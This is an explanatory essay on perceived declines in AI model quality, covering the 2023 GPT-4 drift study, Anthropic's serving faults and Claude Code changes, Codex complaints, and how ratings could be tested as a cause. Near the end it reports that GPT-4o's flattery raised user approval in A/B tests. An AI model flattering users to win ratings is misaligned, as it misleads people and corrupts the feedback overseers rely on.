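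In the months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, many enthusiasts became convinced that it had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared its March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered to software developers. They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Over the same period, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

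All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested 500 composite numbers instead and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. Even when the March version wrote out its reasoning, it listed the possible divisors and then said none of them worked, without doing the division.

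Suppose a model says "prime" with probability s, whatever the number, and a share π of the test numbers is prime. Its expected accuracy is

π × s + (1 − π) × (1 − s)

Suppose a model says "prime" at a fixed rate without checking the number. If every number in the test is prime, its expected accuracy equals that rate, so the test measures only how often the model says "prime". If half the numbers are prime, its expected accuracy is 50% whatever the rate.

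Chen and colleagues revised their test to use 1,000 numbers, half of them composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version did no better than chance, but the March version scored too high to have only been guessing. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. The two teams probably disagree because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by checking the last digit. The March version may have been able to spot only the easy composites.

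So some of the decline was real, but the model may have got worse at following instructions more than at arithmetic. The June version mostly failed to follow the request to think step by step, and its answers to the original questions averaged 3.8 characters, compared with 821 for the March version. On another task, counting "happy numbers" (which are defined using the squares of their digits), the same request raised the March version's accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%, but the June version's only from 32.0% to 35.2%. Without the request, the June version was slightly more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, and argue that routine fine-tuning after release mostly changes the behaviour.

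The programming results are a clearer example. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version added formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version's share was 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version. A developer whose software ran the answers automatically would have seen many more failures, even though the code had improved for anyone copying it out of a chat window.

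Users can also disagree because a model can get better on some questions and worse on others, which an average hides. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. At most 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4.0% went from wrong to right.

The study offers no evidence that ratings caused the changes it found. Chen and colleagues mention user feedback as one of several things that can go into an update, but OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed between March and June.

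### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in *serving*, the process of running a finished model for its users.

From 5 August, some short requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went to servers meant for very long inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

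Later in August, a wrong setting caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and make obvious errors in some code. Another change exposed a fault in the software that finds the most probable next words. The fault could produce completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing that the underlying problem had been solved.

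Even a rare fault can reach many people. If 0.8% of messages go to the wrong server and each message is routed independently, someone who sends 44 messages has about a 30% chance that at least one is misrouted. In practice, after the wrong server answered one message, it usually received the follow-ups too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed none.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admitted relying too heavily on noisy tests. If a fault ruined 0.8% of answers, a model that normally scores 80% on a 500-question benchmark would score about 79.4%, and chance alone can easily move such a score by a point or two.

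User reports did better, though slowly. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough that the company opened an investigation. But when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. Later reports about an older model, Opus 3, led Anthropic to undo one of the faulty changes for that model too. A thumbs-down can also give engineers an example to examine, which matters because the company's privacy rules limit their access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback.

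### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar wave of complaints followed in early 2026. Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD analysed thousands of Claude Code sessions and concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reported that some users guessed Anthropic was trying to save money. Benchmark results that seemed to confirm the decline also circulated, but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that they came from different sets of tests. He saw little change on the tests that the sets had in common.

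In April, the company identified three causes in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. None involved retraining.

| Change to Claude Code | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| Fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an hour's pause | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices |
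| Instruction to keep most final answers under 100 words | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic's staff did not reproduce the problems at first, either in their own use or in the company's evaluations. The word limit had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers did not find its effect on performance until they removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic said that users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the faults.

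User feedback had also prompted the first of the three changes. People had complained that the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic's tests suggested that less reasoning would lower quality only slightly. Acting on these complaints made the answers worse, without any training on ratings, and further complaints persuaded the company to reverse the change.

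These changes may not explain everything Laurenzo saw, since the earliest was made in March. Claude Code had also begun to show less of the model's reasoning, and a member of its team acknowledged that such changes in presentation affect how users perceive performance.

### When the users have changed

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison thought it more likely that people were noticing GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off (*Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*). In an April 2026 post about Anthropic's update, Willison (2026) accepted that the complaints about Claude Code came from real problems, though not in the models themselves.

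His earlier explanation can still apply elsewhere. Suppose a model answers 80% of each person's questions well and never changes. About a third of new users will get good answers to their first five questions (0.8⁵ is 0.33). They may expect this to continue, and then think the model has got worse when only about 80% of its later answers are good.

People also give a model harder work as they get used to it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's week-long investigation into users' complaints in autumn 2025 about Codex, its programming agent. The company found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a fault that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. But users had also connected Codex to more outside tools, and a growing share of sessions ran so long that the model had to summarise the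 conversation and continue from the summary. Performance fell with each summary, so people who moved on to longer tasks could get worse results from the same model.

A week's search can also miss problems. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes tracing another problem in January 2026 to a release from 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings.

### What it would take to blame ratings

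Each of these explanations calls for a different test.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Put the same questions to the old and new versions, with the same instructions |
| A new system prompt or default setting | Keep the model fixed and undo the changes one at a time |
| Routing to another model | Record which model wrote each answer |
| A serving fault | Compare the same model's answers on different servers |
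| Rising expectations | Have people judge old and new answers without knowing which is which |

Users may complain because they have been switched to a different model without noticing. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans who use up their allowance of GPT-6 messages get answers from GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version, and might think that GPT-6 has suddenly got worse.

Luna did become less accurate in October 2026. OpenAI updated it on 29 October to give shorter and less flattering answers, and found that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). It still made fewer errors than the August model it had replaced. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, answers became about 12% shorter and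 the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. On the harder questions it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. A mental health score fell from 51.7 to 48.7, with a standard error of about one point for the new version.

This is good evidence of a decline, because OpenAI ran the same tests on two dated versions of the model. It doesn't identify the cause, because the published results don't separate the effect of less flattery from that of shorter answers. The later version was meant to flatter less and was less accurate, whereas GPT-5 had been both less sycophantic and more accurate than GPT-4o.

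To show that ratings made a model worse, a company would need to compare two versions that differ only in whether their training used ratings. Both would have to start from the same model and run with the same system prompt on the same hardware. A third version, trained on the same answers with the thumbs shuffled at random, would separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of extra training. The company would then test all three on fixed questions with known answers. Given the 2023 dispute, it should balance the questions so that a model can't score well by always giving the same reply, and mark the content separately from the format.

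No company has published such a test for a model that users complained about. OpenAI linked user ratings to the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025, but did not publish this comparison. In its experiment with hearts, Meta varied only the weight given to the user signal, but reported no test of factual accuracy.

### Ratings as an alarm

Anthropic relied on feedback in its two investigations without training on it. When feedback is used this way, a rise in complaints prompts engineers to look for a fault. Careless raters matter less here than in training, because people who press thumbs-down at random do so about as often before a fault as after it, so they add little to any rise. If there is no fault, the engineers lose some time, but the model hasn't been trained on misleading feedback.

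A small rise in thumbs-down ratings is hard to notice. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 0.5% of answers, and a fault affects 0.8% of answers and raises the thumbs-down rate on those to 5%. The overall rate rises only to 0.536%. In a million answers, that is 360 more thumbs-downs than the usual 5,000, about five times the typical random variation. But if the usual rate drifts by 10% from week to week as different people use the product, a 7% rise will look normal.

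Sorting the complaints by server would make the same fault obvious, because the faulty servers would produce complaints at ten times the usual rate. OpenAI did something similar during the Codex investigation. It rebuilt the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that produced it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

This kind of alarm works only if users dislike the fault. GPT-4o's flattery raised approval in OpenAI's A/B tests, so a monitor that counted thumbs-downs might have shown an improvement. The same could happen with Luna if users enjoy the shorter answers and don't notice the extra errors.
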